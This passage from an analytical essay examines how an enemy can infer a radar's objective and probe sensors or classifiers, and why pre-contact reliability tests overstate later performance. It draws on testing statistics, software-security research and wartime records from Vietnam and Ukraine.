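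An imaginary radar C maximises the product of the two drones' beam times. Its best response is (0.5, 1) at prices of (1, 0.5), and (1, 0.5) at prices of (0.5, 1). Both responses have a product of 0.5, and each would have cost 1.25 in the other epoch, a quarter more than the budget. If radar C gives radar A's responses, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), the product falls by 4%, to 0.48, and the excess cost falls by 60%, from 0.25 to 0.1. If it gives both drones about 0.67 units in both epochs, the excess disappears, but the product is 11% below its maximum.

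A little masking barely reduces a radar's performance because its objective is nearly flat around its best point. For radar C, the loss grows with the square of the departure from that point, while the excess cost shrinks in direct proportion to the departure. The observer would see the same responses from radar A and from a masked radar C. If radar C stopped masking when an attack began, it would spend less time on the steady drone and more on the erratic one than the observer expected.

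Published estimates of the performance lost to masking are less definite than this example. Pattanayak and colleagues simulated 50 probes with four components each, for both waveform and beam choices, and found that the loss rose with the amount of masking. They call the loss small but summarise it without a percentage, as does Krishnamurthy in 2025. The loss also depends heavily on the objective. For the same amount of masking, a radar maximising a sum of squares needed changes about ten times smaller than one maximising a sum of square roots. In both cases the simulation measures loss in units of the objective, which doesn't show how many metres of tracking accuracy the radar would give up or how many targets it would miss.

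When the observer's measurements contain errors, the radar can instead try to make the statistical test wrongly conclude that it isn't optimising. Pattanayak and colleagues tested this against observers who accepted false-rejection rates of 5%, 10% and 20%. Stronger masking fooled the observers more often but reduced the radar's performance more. The radar also had to depart further from its optimal behaviour to fool observers with lower rates, because they require stronger evidence before concluding that a radar isn't optimising. At the extreme, a radar that gives the same response to every probe hides its objective completely but no longer adapts.

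The masking program also has advantages a radar in service would lack. It calculates all 50 responses together, so its first response already accounts for later probes. When measurements are noisy, it is also given the distribution of the observer's errors. Pattanayak and colleagues assume that the observer doesn't suspect masking, and they leave the contest between a masking radar and a suspicious observer for future work.

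### From the model to a working radar

Before running Afriat's test, the observer has to know what limits the radar, because a wrong assumption can make a radar that is pursuing an objective look as if it has none. In both epochs, radar B used 1.2 units of beam time and gave two-thirds of it to the steadier drone. An engineer could have written that rule to divide a fixed amount of time and favor steady drones, which are more likely to be on an attack run. Radar B fails the test because its real limit is time and its priorities depend on how the drones fly, whereas the test assumes price-weighted spending and a fixed objective. Pattanayak and colleagues model beam allocation differently from the 2020 paper. They assume that the observer knows the objective, which changes with the drones' movements, but doesn't know the radar's limit.

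The straight-line budget also simplifies the choice of waveform. In Krishnamurthy and colleagues' formulas for two simple pulses, a longer pulse measures speed more precisely and distance less precisely. At a given signal-to-noise ratio, the product of the two precisions is the same for every pulse length, so the available choices lie on a curve. The researchers offer a version of the test for curved budgets, but the observer has to know the curve.

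Measuring the responses may be harder still. A receiver on a drone can time how long the beam points at it, and an observer can record the shape of a pulse. But the precision the radar gets from the pulse also depends on the signal-to-noise ratio inside its receiver, which it doesn't transmit. The PALLADIUM team could likewise measure a Soviet radar's power by listening, but not its sensitivity. In the field, there would be errors in both the radar's measurements of the drone's movements and the observer's measurements of the radar's responses. Krishnamurthy and colleagues analyse each kind of error separately and say that they could not analyse the test with both.

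The results of the 2020 and 2022 papers come from simulated radars that either optimise or respond at random. The simulations show that the mathematics works when its assumptions hold, but not how often a working radar, with its fixed rules, software limits and human operators, would meet those assumptions. Krishnamurthy says his interest in the problem came partly from work with a radar company, but his 2025 chapter on revealed preferences reports no trial against a working radar.

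Correctly inferring a radar's objective may help the enemy predict how it will divide its time, but doesn't by itself reveal a gap in the defence, because whether a thinly tracked drone gets through still depends on the classifier, the crew and the weapon. An enemy looking for a gap might learn more from how accurately the radar tracks each drone. *Adversarial Radar Inference* (Krishnamurthy, Pattanayak and colleagues, 2020) shows how an observer who knows a drone's true path could use the radar's actions to estimate the position the radar has calculated for the drone and the accuracy of its sensor. In the simplest version, the observer applies a standard tracking calculation to the radar's estimate instead of to the drone. This doesn't require the radar to have an objective, but the observer needs a model of how the radar's actions depend on its track.

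## Why can a reliability figure from before first contact be too high later?

Acceptance tests usually end before first contact. Their reliability figure may have been accurate at the time, but a month into a campaign it can be far too high, even if the system has not changed, because the enemy no longer sends the mix of targets that the testers flew.

### What 299 successes show

A simple acceptance test for anything that either works or fails is to run a set number of trials and reject the system if it fails even once. Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers*, give the number of trials as

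$$N=\frac{\ln(1-c)}{\ln(1-p)},$$

where $c$ is the confidence that the tester wants and $p$ is the failure rate that the test has to rule out. For 99% reliability with 95% confidence the answer is 298.07, which means 299 trials. A system that fails on exactly 1% of inputs would succeed in all 299 with a probability of $0.99^{299}$, just under 5%, and a worse system would pass less often. If the tester wants to allow one failure, the number of trials rises to 473.

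Engineers often run far fewer trials when each one is expensive. For example, 29 successes in 29 trials show at least 90% reliability with 95% confidence. *Binomial Distribution* (Collins, 2010), a US Army Research Laboratory guide for statisticians, also gives 29 for this kind of test, but its summary swaps the two percentages.

The formula assumes what Collins calls identical independent trials, in which each trial has the same chance of failure and no effect on the others. This is often reasonable in a factory, because testing a sample of bolts doesn't change the rest of the batch. Process Excellence Network's *Pocket Stats, part 3* applies the same arithmetic to incoming deliveries. Zhao and colleagues also assume that successive inputs to a classifier are independent.

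Targets differ from one another more than bolts do. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues tested software that estimates whether a shopper is old enough to buy restricted goods. They treat the formula as a rule of thumb because the software isn't equally likely to misjudge every face. They also left out very young and very old faces, which the software would almost certainly have judged correctly and which would have inflated its score. Such differences don't make the calculation wrong if the testers draw targets at random from the mix the system will later face, because each draw then has the same overall chance of failure, but they matter a great deal if an enemy chooses the targets.

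Two detectors could each be 99% reliable against the testers' mix of drones but fail in different ways. The noisy detector misses each design on 1% of flights, at random. The patchy detector catches 99% of the designs every time and never catches the rest. Both have the same chance of passing the 299-trial test. If a drone gets through and the enemy sends an identical one, the second drone has a 1% chance of getting past the noisy detector but is certain to get past the patchy one.

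A learning enemy breaks the assumption that later inputs come from the same distribution as the test inputs. The enemy also chooses each input based on earlier results, so later engagements are no longer independent, even if the 299 trials met every condition. Inputs can change without an enemy too, often gradually according to the National Academies, as when dirt builds up on a sensor, but an enemy who has found a gap can change them overnight.

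Civilian buyers can partly protect themselves by describing how they will use a product. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) says that a reliability assessment must specify the intended use and what counts as a failure. The owner of an air-defence battery can't specify its use as confidently, because the enemy decides what the battery will have to detect.

### The tester's sample is also a search budget

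Suppose that 1% of the tactics available to an enemy get past the system, and that the enemy tries tactics at random. The chance that 299 probes all fail is again $0.99^{299}$, or about 5%, so the enemy has about a 95% chance of finding at least one tactic that works within 299 probes. The average search takes 100 probes, and half of all searches end within 69.

For any system, the chance of passing a zero-failure test equals the chance that an enemy who makes the same number of random probes finds nothing. A system that fails on 0.5% of inputs passes the 299-trial test 22% of the time, and an enemy who makes 299 random probes finds at least one failure 78% of the time. An enemy who can make as many probes as the tester ran trials therefore has a fair chance of finding a failure the tester missed.

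A test with no failures doesn't show that such a gap exists. The system may be much better than 99% reliable, and if only one tactic in 10,000 defeats it, a random search takes 10,000 probes on average to find one. But 299 successes aren't enough to reliably distinguish that system from one with a gap that takes a few hundred probes to find.

The symmetry also holds only if the enemy draws tactics from the same mix as the testers. An enemy who already prefers small, slow drones would enter the first imaginary detector's triangular failure region more often than the testers did, even without learning anything. An enemy who prefers fast jets might take longer to find that region than the testers' figure implies.

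The formula requires testers to sample at random, but the enemy doesn't have to. The earlier example of four features at eight levels each has 4,096 combinations. If 1% of them evade the detector, a random search takes about 100 probes, while a search along one feature at a time takes 12 error-free probes. The guided search is faster because the evading combinations are clustered and each reaction indicates where to look next. If they were scattered randomly, the enemy could do no better than try untested combinations one by one.

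### Find, then exploit

In a simple model, the enemy sends 20 drones a day, each with a different, randomly chosen tactic, and 1% of them get through. It takes an average of 100 drones, or five days, to find a successful tactic. The enemy then uses only that tactic, which works 90% of the time, until the defender fixes the gap and the search starts again.

If a fix takes 30 days, an average cycle has five days at 99% reliability and 30 days at 10%, so the average reliability is about 23%. With a two-day fix, it is about 74%. In general,

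$$\bar R=\frac{D(1-p)+F(1-s)}{D+F},\qquad D=\frac{1}{pq},$$

where $p$ is the chance that a random probe gets through, $q$ is the number of probes a day, $D$ is the average search time in days, $F$ is the time to a fix, and $s$ is the success rate of the tactic once found. This is illustrative arithmetic, not an estimate for any real weapon.

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Search time | Average with 30-day fixes | Average with 2-day fixes |
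|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5 days | 23% | 74% |
| Guided search needs only 20 probes | 1 day | 13% | 40% |
| Discovered tactic works half the time | 5 days | 57% | 85% |
| Only 0.1% of random probes get through | 50 days | 66% | 96% |

In this model, reducing the fix time from 30 days to two raises average reliability from 23% to 74%. Instead making the system ten times less likely to fail in the original test raises it only to 66%. That improvement would also be hard to verify, because showing 99.9% reliability with 95% confidence takes 2,995 trials without a failure.

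The averages are somewhat misleading. In the two-day case, the system is 99% reliable for about five days and 10% reliable for the next two, so it is never at its 74% average. A commander who saw only the first few days of the campaign would think the acceptance test had been right.

Several assumptions favour the defender. One is that the enemy sends 20 drones a day both while searching for a gap and while exploiting it. A real enemy might hold most of its drones back until it found a gap. If it then sent 100 a day, average reliability per drone would be 13% with 30-day fixes and 40% with two-day fixes. The enemy might also find a gap and not use it until the day of a major attack. The defender would then have no reason to start work on a fix, and reliability on that day would be 10%, however quickly the engineers could have responded.

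Other assumptions favour the enemy. In the model, the enemy recognises a real gap at the first success and switches to it immediately, though in practice confirming the gap could take dozens of flights. The enemy also finds new gaps as easily after each fix as before, which would be true only if there were very many gaps.

### When the early figure holds

The enemy may get no usable feedback. If 1% of its drones get through but it can't tell which ones, it has no reason to change its mix, and the 99% figure still holds, even for the patchy detector. This is easier to imagine for a reconnaissance drone that never transmits than for an attack drone, because damage to the target may reveal which drone got through.

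A miss may also be impossible to reproduce. Every success against the noisy detector is luck, so a repeated tactic succeeds 1% of the time rather than 90%, and average reliability stays at 99%. Real systems probably have both kinds of miss. Suppose half the successful probes in the model are luck and the enemy wastes a day on each of these before giving it up. The enemy then takes 11 days on average to start exploiting a real gap, and average reliability rises from 23% to 34% with 30-day fixes, and from 74% to 85% with two-day fixes.

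Fixes can eventually eliminate the failure region. Suppose that the 1% consists of ten separate gaps of equal size and that each fix closes one without opening another. The adversary takes five days on average to find the first gap, ten to find the sixth and 50 to find the last. If each fix takes two days, the defender closes the last gap after about 166 days, and the system's average reliability over that period is 89%. If each fix takes 30 days, the defender needs about 446 days and the average is 39%. In both cases the system ends up more reliable than it was in the acceptance test, but the slower defender suffers far greater losses before then.

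The enemy may misread the results of its probes. If a drone drew no fire because the crew was unable to shoot, the enemy might mistake its route for a gap and send every later drone that way, even though the detector works perfectly there. Once the crew could fire again, reliability would be higher than in the test. The defender also benefits when the enemy abandons a real gap. If a tactic works 90% of the time, one enemy in ten loses the next drone after discovering it, and some of those enemies will stop using the tactic.

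### What software testing predicts

Software has a similar problem and a much larger public record. A bug is a small failure region: some inputs trigger it, and the rest don't. Brady, Anderson and Ball (1999), in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*, asked why large programs become reliable so slowly. If bug $i$ affects a share $E_i$ of inputs, it survives $t$ random tests with a probability of about $e^{-E_it}$. One bug's expected contribution to the failure rate therefore falls off quickly. But a large program has many bugs of very different sizes, and when the testers fix each one they find, the total falls much more slowly:

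$$E(t)=\sum_i E_i e^{-E_i t}\approx\frac{k}{t}.$$

The constant $k$ depends on the program's initial quality and on how much of its input space the tests cover.

Suppose a program has one bug that affects a tenth of inputs, another that affects a hundredth, another that affects a thousandth, and so on. After 100 random tests, the first bug is almost certainly gone, and the expected failure rate is 0.47%. After 1,000 tests it is 0.047%, so the program needs ten times as much testing to become ten times as reliable. Brady and colleagues report that this pattern agrees with data on commercial software, including the bug history of IBM mainframes.

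The same example shows why more testing may not lower an enemy's chance of finding a bug if the enemy also probes more. If the enemy makes 100 random probes after the 100 tests, the chance of finding a surviving bug is about 31%. After 1,000 tests and 1,000 probes, it is still about 31%, because the remaining bugs are smaller but the enemy has searched for longer.

Brady and colleagues also prove that testing removes no more bugs than it must for the program to pass its tests. Many small bugs remain, and a change in how people use the program can trigger them. They add that a tester's measurements give "virtually no further information" about how the program will perform for a customer whose inputs are different. In their experience, when one team finishes with a program and another takes over, the second often finds important bugs quite quickly. An enemy at first contact is in much the same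 position as the second team.

The model behind the $k/t$ rule assumes that the statistics of the tests stay fixed. This holds for a tester who samples at random but not for an enemy who uses each result to choose the next probe. The rule therefore describes how the testers' progress slows down, and probably overstates how long such an enemy would need.

### Testers and attackers

In *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent*, Anderson applies the model to security flaws and proves that, under ideal conditions, publishing a program's source code helps attackers and defenders equally. If secrecy makes every flaw five times harder to find, attackers find flaws five times more slowly, but testers working under the same secrecy have removed fewer of them, and the two effects cancel out. A weapon's designer gains from secrecy only if the testers have better access than the enemy, as they often do.

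The proof assumes that a system has many independent flaws, and that people find them at random and fix them at once. Anderson examines what happens when these conditions fail. According to a study he cites, IBM fixed mainframe bugs, on average, only the eighth time customers reported them. He also says that paid evaluators are often much worse at finding flaws than the people who attack a system after its release. If that is true of weapons, an acceptance test by a friendly team would overstate reliability even if the enemy made only as many probes as the team did.

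Flaws may also be related, so finding one can lead to others. Banks had used special processors to protect cash-machine PINs for about 20 years, and few people outside the industry had paid attention to them. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and Anderson describes the technology as largely ineffective by the time he was writing. The long quiet period had been little evidence of security, because hardly anyone had been attacking the processors.

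Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* gives a numerical example of how large the attacker's advantage can be. A program has a million bugs, each of which appears once in a billion hours of testing. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours finds one bug on average, while the defender benefits from ten million hours of testing in a year. Anderson says the defender finds 100,000 bugs in that year and has a 10% chance of having found the attacker's. His own assumptions give about 10,000 bugs and a 1% chance, which strengthens his point. The defender has done 10,000 times as much testing as the attacker and has almost certainly still missed the attacker's bug.

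This result depends on the number of bugs. If there were ten instead of a million, a defender with that much more testing would have found them all long before. It isn't clear which case is closer to a fielded detector. A detector based on a simple threshold, like the imaginary one that adds echo and speed, may have only one connected failure region, while a learned image classifier could have a huge number of small ones. Anderson also mentions that one fix can remove many flaws at once, as when a new compiler eliminates a class of programming errors. Lowering a detector's threshold is a comparable fix.

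### The honeymoon before the first flaw

The first flaw in a software release often takes longer to find than the second, even though the easy flaws are still there at release, so bugs alone don't determine how quickly attackers find flaws. In *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, Clark, Frei and colleagues (2010) examined 700 releases of 38 widely used programs. They compared the time from release to the first publicly reported exploitable flaw with the time from the first flaw to the second. The first wait, which they call the honeymoon, was longer in 431 releases, or 62%. The median honeymoon was 110 days, and the median ratio of the first wait to the second was 1.54.

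Clark and colleagues attribute the honeymoon mainly to attackers' unfamiliarity with the program. They found that 77% of the first flaws were already in earlier versions, so those flaws can't have been especially easy to find. The ratio was also almost twice as high when the first flaw was in new code as when it was in old code. They suggest that finding one flaw makes the next easier to find because the second may resemble the first, or because the attacker can use the same tools. News of the first flaw may also attract more attackers.

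The evidence for a honeymoon is weaker than those figures suggest. If people found flaws at a constant rate, the first wait would still be longer than the second in half of all releases, and 62% is only moderately higher. The releases also aren't independent, because one flaw in shared code can affect many versions. About a fifth of the first flaws were already public when the new version came out. When Clark and colleagues took those into account, the median wait fell to 83 days and the median ratio fell to 1.0, so the typical release had no honeymoon. Their unadjusted medians also contain an unexplained inconsistency, because the ratios for open-source and closed-source programs, 1.23 and 1.48, are both below the overall median.

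A companion position paper, Clark, Blaze and Smith's *Blood in the Water*, looks for the same pattern outside ordinary software. One example is the Needham-Schroeder protocol, which two computers use to establish each other's identity. After a long quiet period, a researcher published an attack on it in 1995, and four more attacks followed in each of the next two years. This looks like the experience with cash machines. But the paper uses a few chosen examples and counts publications, so the pattern could reflect a fashion among researchers rather than growing skill.

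In the find-then-exploit model, every search takes five days on average. If later searches were shorter than the first by the ratio of 1.54, they would average about 3.2 days. Average reliability in the later cycles would then fall from 23% to 19% with 30-day fixes, and from 74% to 65% with two-day fixes. The defender would do worse as the campaign went on, even if engineers fixed gaps as quickly as before.

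### How far the comparison carries to weapons

The reasoning about distributions carries over best. Brady and colleagues argue that test results mean little once the inputs change, and that argument doesn't depend on anything specific to software. Neither does the point that a defender has to find many gaps while an attacker needs only one.

The time scales from software are much less likely to apply to weapons. Unless the enemy has captured a weapon, each probe requires far more resources than an attack on a purchased copy of a program, so the search may take longer than it does for software. Fixes may also be slower. A software company can send every customer the same patch, although many delay installing it, while changing a radar's hardware may require engineers to visit every site.

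A sensor's misses are also harder to repeat than a program's errors. The model's 90% success rate may therefore be too high for many sensors, though it would be low for an ordinary software flaw.

A program's honeymoon begins on release, because attackers can get the program that day, but a weapon's begins at first contact. Ten years of service without a known gap is therefore weak evidence of reliability if the weapon spent those years in storage or on exercises that no enemy could watch.

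The findings on old code suggest that a new weapon may have a shorter honeymoon if it reuses parts of an old one. An enemy who has learned how a classifier behaves in one radar may know where to start probing the next radar that uses it. If a weakness the enemy already found is still there, the enemy won't need to search, just as some programs go on sale with flaws that are already public. This is an inference from software, and testing it would require the dates of each weapon's first contact and first repeated failure. Wartime records come closest to providing those dates.

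## What do wartime records show after an enemy has seen a weapon?

Several wartime records show a weapon's success rate falling soon after the enemy first encountered it. Most give little more than monthly percentages, which can fall for reasons unrelated to probing.

Suppose a battery stops 95% of fast drones and 35% of slow ones, and nine in ten of the enemy's drones are fast. It stops 89% overall. If the enemy switches to nine slow drones in ten, the figure drops to 41%. It drops to about 45% if the enemy instead jams the radar and halves the success rate against both types, or if the battery has no missiles on half the nights. These cases are hard to tell apart from the overall percentage alone.

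Separate counts for each type of drone would show the change in the mix, because the battery would still stop 95% of one type and 35% of the other. A count of the engagements in which the battery fired would distinguish jamming from empty launchers. But a change in the mix wouldn't prove that the enemy had probed the battery, since the enemy might have read a stolen manual or run out of fast drones. Proving that it had would require evidence of what the enemy presented, what reaction it saw and how it used what it learned.

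One small episode from Ukraine meets most of that standard. In *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, Maurin (2026) describes a fake radio call he made from a command post at Pokrovsk on the night of 5 January 2025. His unit knew that Russian troops were listening, but not which side held a trench that its men were due to occupy the next day. He pretended to be in the trench and called for help. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two soldiers and an unarmed third person coming out of a bunker to check the trench. The call probed people rather than a sensor, and Maurin's is the only account of it. Still, he knew exactly what he had broadcast, and the reaction came so quickly that few other causes are likely. The larger records are much harder to interpret.

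### Guided shells and satellite jamming

Excalibur is an American artillery shell that uses GPS to steer towards coordinates set before firing. Kyiv Post relays figures that the New York Times and the Washington Post obtained from classified reports on nearly 3,000 of these shells. Ukrainian crews fired them from American howitzers on three fronts between December 2022 and August 2023. The hit rate fell from 55% in January to 6% in August.

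The sample is large, but the data for the later months were incomplete, and the published accounts don't include how close a shell had to land to count as a hit. One artillery commander said his unit gave up on Excalibur in early 2023 because it was ineffective, so the August figure probably leaves out some of the crews with the worst results.

The costs don't quite match the hit rates either. The cost of each successful strike reportedly rose from $300,000 to $1.9 million. At a 55% hit rate, $300,000 per successful strike implies a price of about $165,000 a shell. At that price, a 6% hit rate would bring the cost to about $2.75 million, while a cost of $1.9 million implies a hit rate of nearly 9%. The two sets of figures may cover different months or different groups of shells.

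Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a US think-tank, reported a much steeper decline to Congress. According to his *Too Critical to Fail*, Excalibur's success rate fell from 70% when Ukraine first used it to 6% after six weeks. If the fall was steady, the rate halved about every 12 days. The newspapers' figures imply that it halved only every nine or ten weeks. Both could be true if Patt's figures describe one part of the front and the newspapers' figures average over places that Russian jammers reached at different times, but neither Patt nor the newspapers say so. A tester who relies on the wrong figures could misjudge how long a new weapon's advantage lasts by a factor of five.

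However fast it happened, this decline is poor evidence that Russian forces learned a decision boundary. Excalibur flies to a set of coordinates and doesn't decide whether to react to a target. A jammer can drown out the satellite signals it uses or replace them with false ones. GPS uses published frequencies, so Russian forces could have prepared their jammers before the first shell arrived. They may have tuned them afterwards by watching where shells landed, which would be learning by trial and error, but the public accounts don't describe this. The jamming raised the failure rate against every target within a jammer's reach, so Russia didn't have to discover which targets the shell already tended to miss.

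Jamming may not explain the whole decline. Programming each shell took time, and Kyiv Post suggests that crews who skipped steps would have missed more often. Wrong target coordinates would also have caused misses. Guided munitions from other countries also became less effective, including some that don't use GPS, and nobody has publicly explained why.

Ukraine began using JDAM kits, which turn ordinary bombs into GPS-guided ones, in February 2023, and their hit rate fell within weeks. Some bombs missed by about 20 metres and others by around a kilometre. The US Air Force expects half of all JDAMs to land within 30 metres even without GPS, if the aircraft gives the bomb an accurate starting position. The largest misses therefore suggest that false GPS signals or an inaccurate starting position contributed, as well as the loss of GPS. Ukraine's Soviet-designed aircraft may not have been able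 to give the bombs all the data they needed. The manufacturer later supplied kits that were more resistant to jamming, and Ukraine kept using them, so the decline was at least partly reversible.

Patt also told Congress that a new weapon in Ukraine is most effective for about two weeks before countermeasures appear, and that a radio lasts about three months before it needs reprogramming or replacement. He said Ukrainian units that can reprogram their own drones have about 50% "efficiency", while units that rely on outside companies struggle to reach 20%. This suggests that reprogramming drones quickly helps, but he gave no sample sizes, and units with their own programmers may also have better pilots.

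### The SA-2 over Vietnam

Histories of the air war over Vietnam usually repeat American counts of about 18 SA-2 missiles fired for each aircraft lost in 1965, 35 in 1966, 57 in 1967 and 107 in 1968. On those figures, the share of missiles that brought down an aircraft fell from nearly 6% to less than 1%.

The Americans, who were the enemy in this case, fitted aircraft with warning receivers and jammers, attacked the missile sites' radars, and taught pilots to turn hard into an approaching missile. The North Vietnamese crews adapted too, by keeping their radars off until the last moment, moving their launchers often and building dummy sites. The rising number of missiles fired for each aircraft shot down suggests that the Americans adapted faster, at least until 1968.

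The ratio also has weaknesses. It doubles if crews start firing two missiles at each target instead of one, even if each engagement is as likely to succeed as before. The 1968 figure is based on only a few losses in a year when the United States cut back and then halted its bombing of North Vietnam. Counting only aircraft shot down by missiles also understates the SA-2's effect, because pilots who flew low to avoid the missiles came within range of guns.

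American intelligence used provoked SA-2 reactions, including those in United Effort, but mainly to learn the missile's signals. Like the Excalibur figures, the SA-2's record mostly shows how countermeasures raise failure rates.

### Patriot against Iskander and Kinzhal

The American Patriot is Ukraine's main defence against Russian ballistic missiles such as the Iskander-M and Kinzhal. The Moscow Times' *Russia Upgrades Missiles to Evade Ukraine’s Patriot Defenses* cites a Financial Times analysis of Ukrainian Air Force data showing that the interception rate fell from 37% in August 2025 to 6% in September. Officials told the Financial Times that Russia had modified the missiles to dive steeply or swerve near their targets. The US Defense Intelligence Agency also blamed trajectory changes.

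The timing is less clear than those two percentages make it seem. The agency's examples come from 28 June, when Ukraine stopped one of seven missiles, and 9 July, when six of 13 reached their targets. If the missiles were already manoeuvring then, they were doing so in the months when Ukraine had its best results of the year.

The September figure also seems to rest on very few missiles. Welsch, in *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol X*, counted 108 ballistic missiles in October, 240% more than in September. September's total was therefore about 32, and a 6% interception rate means about two interceptions. One more night like 22 October, when Ukraine intercepted six of 11 missiles, would have raised the rate to 19%. The datasets also disagree about the starting point, as Welsch (2025), in *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol VIII*, gives 44% for August.

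RUSI's *Iskander*, a commentary by two analysts at a British defence institute, uses longer periods. The table adds 2026 figures from the Ukrainian Defence Ministry, reported in *Air defense intercepted nearly 5,300 missiles and drones in June, almost 90%* (2026) and Fakti.bg's *Ukrainian Air Force Shoots Down Only 15% of Russian Ballistic Missiles* (2026). The last row comes from NV's *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months* (2026), which divides the Air Force's interception count by an independent group's estimate of launches.

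| Period | Launched | Intercepted | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 to the summer | 128 | 20 | 16% | RUSI |
| June to September 2025 | 179 | 67 | 37% | RUSI |
| 1–24 October 2025 | 78 | 14 | 18% | RUSI |
| June 2026 | Not given | Not given | 40% | Defence Ministry |
| July 2026 | 195 | 29 | 15% | Defence Ministry |
| September to November 2026 | About 331 | 26 | 8% | NV |

The rows don't all count the same types of missile, and the last covers only 83 days. Still, the rate in October 2025 was about the same as at the start of the year, so the summer looks like the exception. If the comparison starts in the spring rather than August, the fall from 37% to 6% looks like the end of a temporary improvement instead of a collapse.

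RUSI also warns against treating such a rate as the chance of stopping any one missile. In most attacks Ukraine stopped either nearly all the missiles or none. Between June and September 2025 it stopped none in 36 of 50 attacks, and 52 of its 67 interceptions came in six engagements. The outcomes within an attack aren't independent, so an analyst can learn much less about Patriot from 179 missiles than from 179 separate trials.

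Many of the missiles never came near a Patriot, because Ukraine had only six batteries and Russia could aim elsewhere. The Straits Times' *Ukraine now struggles to intercept ballistic missiles, data show*, a Bloomberg analysis from July 2026, reports that Russia often directs strikes of fewer than ten missiles at areas without advanced defences. This may be why RUSI found that Ukraine did better against larger attacks. Russia is choosing inputs on which the defence fails, but to do this it needs to know where the batteries are, not how they classify a target.

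Location can't fully explain the fall in interceptions, because the rate had already dropped to 15% over 2024 in places where RUSI knew a Patriot was present, such as Kyiv and Odesa. RUSI considers three causes for the later decline in 2025. One is a steeper trajectory, which brings the missile down faster. The force available for turning grows with the square of speed, so a missile moving twice as fast through the same air can turn with four times the force. But Patriot's newest interceptor, the PAC-3, has hit test targets that were faster than an Iskander, so sharper turns alone shouldn't defeat it. An older interceptor that Ukraine also uses may be more vulnerable.

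Better decoys are another possible cause. An Iskander can release six, and new software might let the decoys send false signals to the interceptor's radar. RUSI finds this plausible but has no concrete evidence beyond reports of a software upgrade. It gives less weight to the idea that large salvos overwhelm the defence, because Ukraine had faced such salvos since the start of the war.

The trajectory explanation requires Russia to have learned less about Patriot than the decoy explanation does. Any missile engineer could work out the advantages of a steeper dive without watching a Patriot, and a Russian engineering association was already describing the Iskander's constant changes of course in 2019. Effective decoys would require some knowledge of how the interceptor's radar processes signals. Russia could have gained that by varying its decoys between attacks and comparing the results,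 but it could also have examined wreckage or used spies. Купновицька (2026) claims in *Росія отримала сигнатури Patriot* that Russia has obtained Patriot's signatures. The claim is unverified, but if it is true, Russia may have learned from other intelligence rather than from probing. The public record doesn't show how Russia chose its modifications.

Defenders also learn from these attacks. According to UNIAN's *Україна передає виробникам Patriot дані про атаки Росії*, Yehor Cherniev, a Ukrainian member of parliament, said that Ukraine passes data on Russian attacks to the makers of the PAC-3 interceptor so that they can improve it. He also said that Russia changes trajectories and makes false launches to confuse the defence. A false launch would be a probe if Russia recorded which batteries reacted and used that information, but Cherniev doesn't say that it does.

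### Empty launchers in 2026

A shortage of interceptors could also explain the 2026 figures. Interfax-Ukraine's *Efficiency of Ukrainian air defense in April exceeds 88%* (2026) quotes the Defence Ministry as saying that Patriot can counter ballistic missiles but that Ukraine lacks interceptors. NV reported that the Pentagon was holding up delivery of about 60 more in the autumn. President Zelensky said that Ukraine was receiving 12 a month, about a quarter of what it had received under the previous US administration.

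A shortage of interceptors can reduce the published interception rate without any change in the weapon. Suppose Russia launches 100 missiles, and Ukraine has enough interceptors to engage 40 of them and stops 75% of those. The published rate is 30%. If interceptor deliveries halve, Ukraine engages 20 missiles and the rate falls to 15%, although Patriot still stops 75% of the missiles it engages. That 75% is Patriot's reliability. The public data aren't enough to calculate it, because doing so requires knowing how many missiles Ukraine tried to stop and how many interceptors it fired at each.

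The interception rate also changed too quickly to fit a lasting gap well. Racurs' *Украинская ПВО перехватила 90% дронов, но только 17% баллистических ракет* gives 17%, apparently for May 2026. The rate was 40% in June and 15% in July. On 15 June Ukraine stopped half of the 40 ballistic and hypersonic missiles in one attack, and three weeks later it stopped none out of 29. If Russia had found a reliable way past Patriot by May, the defenders would have had to counter it in June, and Russia would have had to find another within weeks. The Straits Times reports a simpler pattern, in which interception rates broadly rose when Zelensky announced new deliveries. Those announcements are only a rough guide to how many interceptors Ukraine had, since it keeps its stocks secret.

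Russia was also firing more Iskanders in each attack. In NV's *Patriot batteries struggle to down Russian ballistic missiles without U.S. alerts* (2026), the aviation expert Valerii Romanenko says that delays in American satellite warnings forced Ukraine to use more interceptors against each missile. By October the rate was down to 7%, according to Axe's *How can Ukraine defend against 190 ballistic missiles a month?* (2026).

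The shortage is therefore the best-supported explanation for the lowest rates in 2026. The fall in 2025 is more likely to include a real loss of performance, because several governments reported new manoeuvres and RUSI saw a decline even where Patriots were present. Neither fall shows that Russia learned by probing.

### Thousands of drones a month

Ukraine's defences against long-range attack drones have held up under thousands of probes a month, which suggests that the number of probes is not all that matters. Russia launched 4,207 drones in August 2025 and 5,298 in October, by Welsch's count, and could see which areas they reached. The interception rate was 89% in July, 84% in August, 87% in September and 80% in October. It later returned to about its July level, with the Defence Ministry reporting 89% for April 2026 and 90% for June.

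These are Ukraine's own figures, and they include drones that jamming disabled. About 40% of the drones in October 2025 were unarmed decoys, which may be easier or harder to stop than armed ones. Ukraine's defences also changed throughout the period, including through the addition of new interceptor drones. The later recovery therefore doesn't show that Russia failed to learn, because Russia may have found gaps as quickly as Ukraine closed them. The interception rate also fell more during 2025 than the figures from July onwards suggest. Fewer than 100 drones got through in February, compared with 1,077 in October. Russia launched only about 28% more drones in October than in an average month from January to August, so most of the increase came from the lower interception rate.

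Russia does learn something from these raids. Welsch describes drones that fly ahead of the missiles to scout the defences and wear them down. Citing a Ukrainian news report, he says that Russia times its attacks using the locations and reload times of air-defence systems. Russia could learn both from drones that provoke a battery into firing. This is probing in a broad sense, but it reveals when and where the defence is weak rather than which objects its sensors ignore.

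The decoys come closer to a sensor's decision boundary, but from the opposite direction to an evader, because Russia wants the radar to react to them. Maurin explains that they carry a lens that strengthens their radar echo to resemble an armed drone's. They cost less than $10,000 each, while a Western interceptor missile costs several hundred thousand to several million dollars. Russia probably didn't need many trials to choose the lens, since any engineer who knows the armed drone's echo can calculate what the decoy needs.

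### Striped trucks

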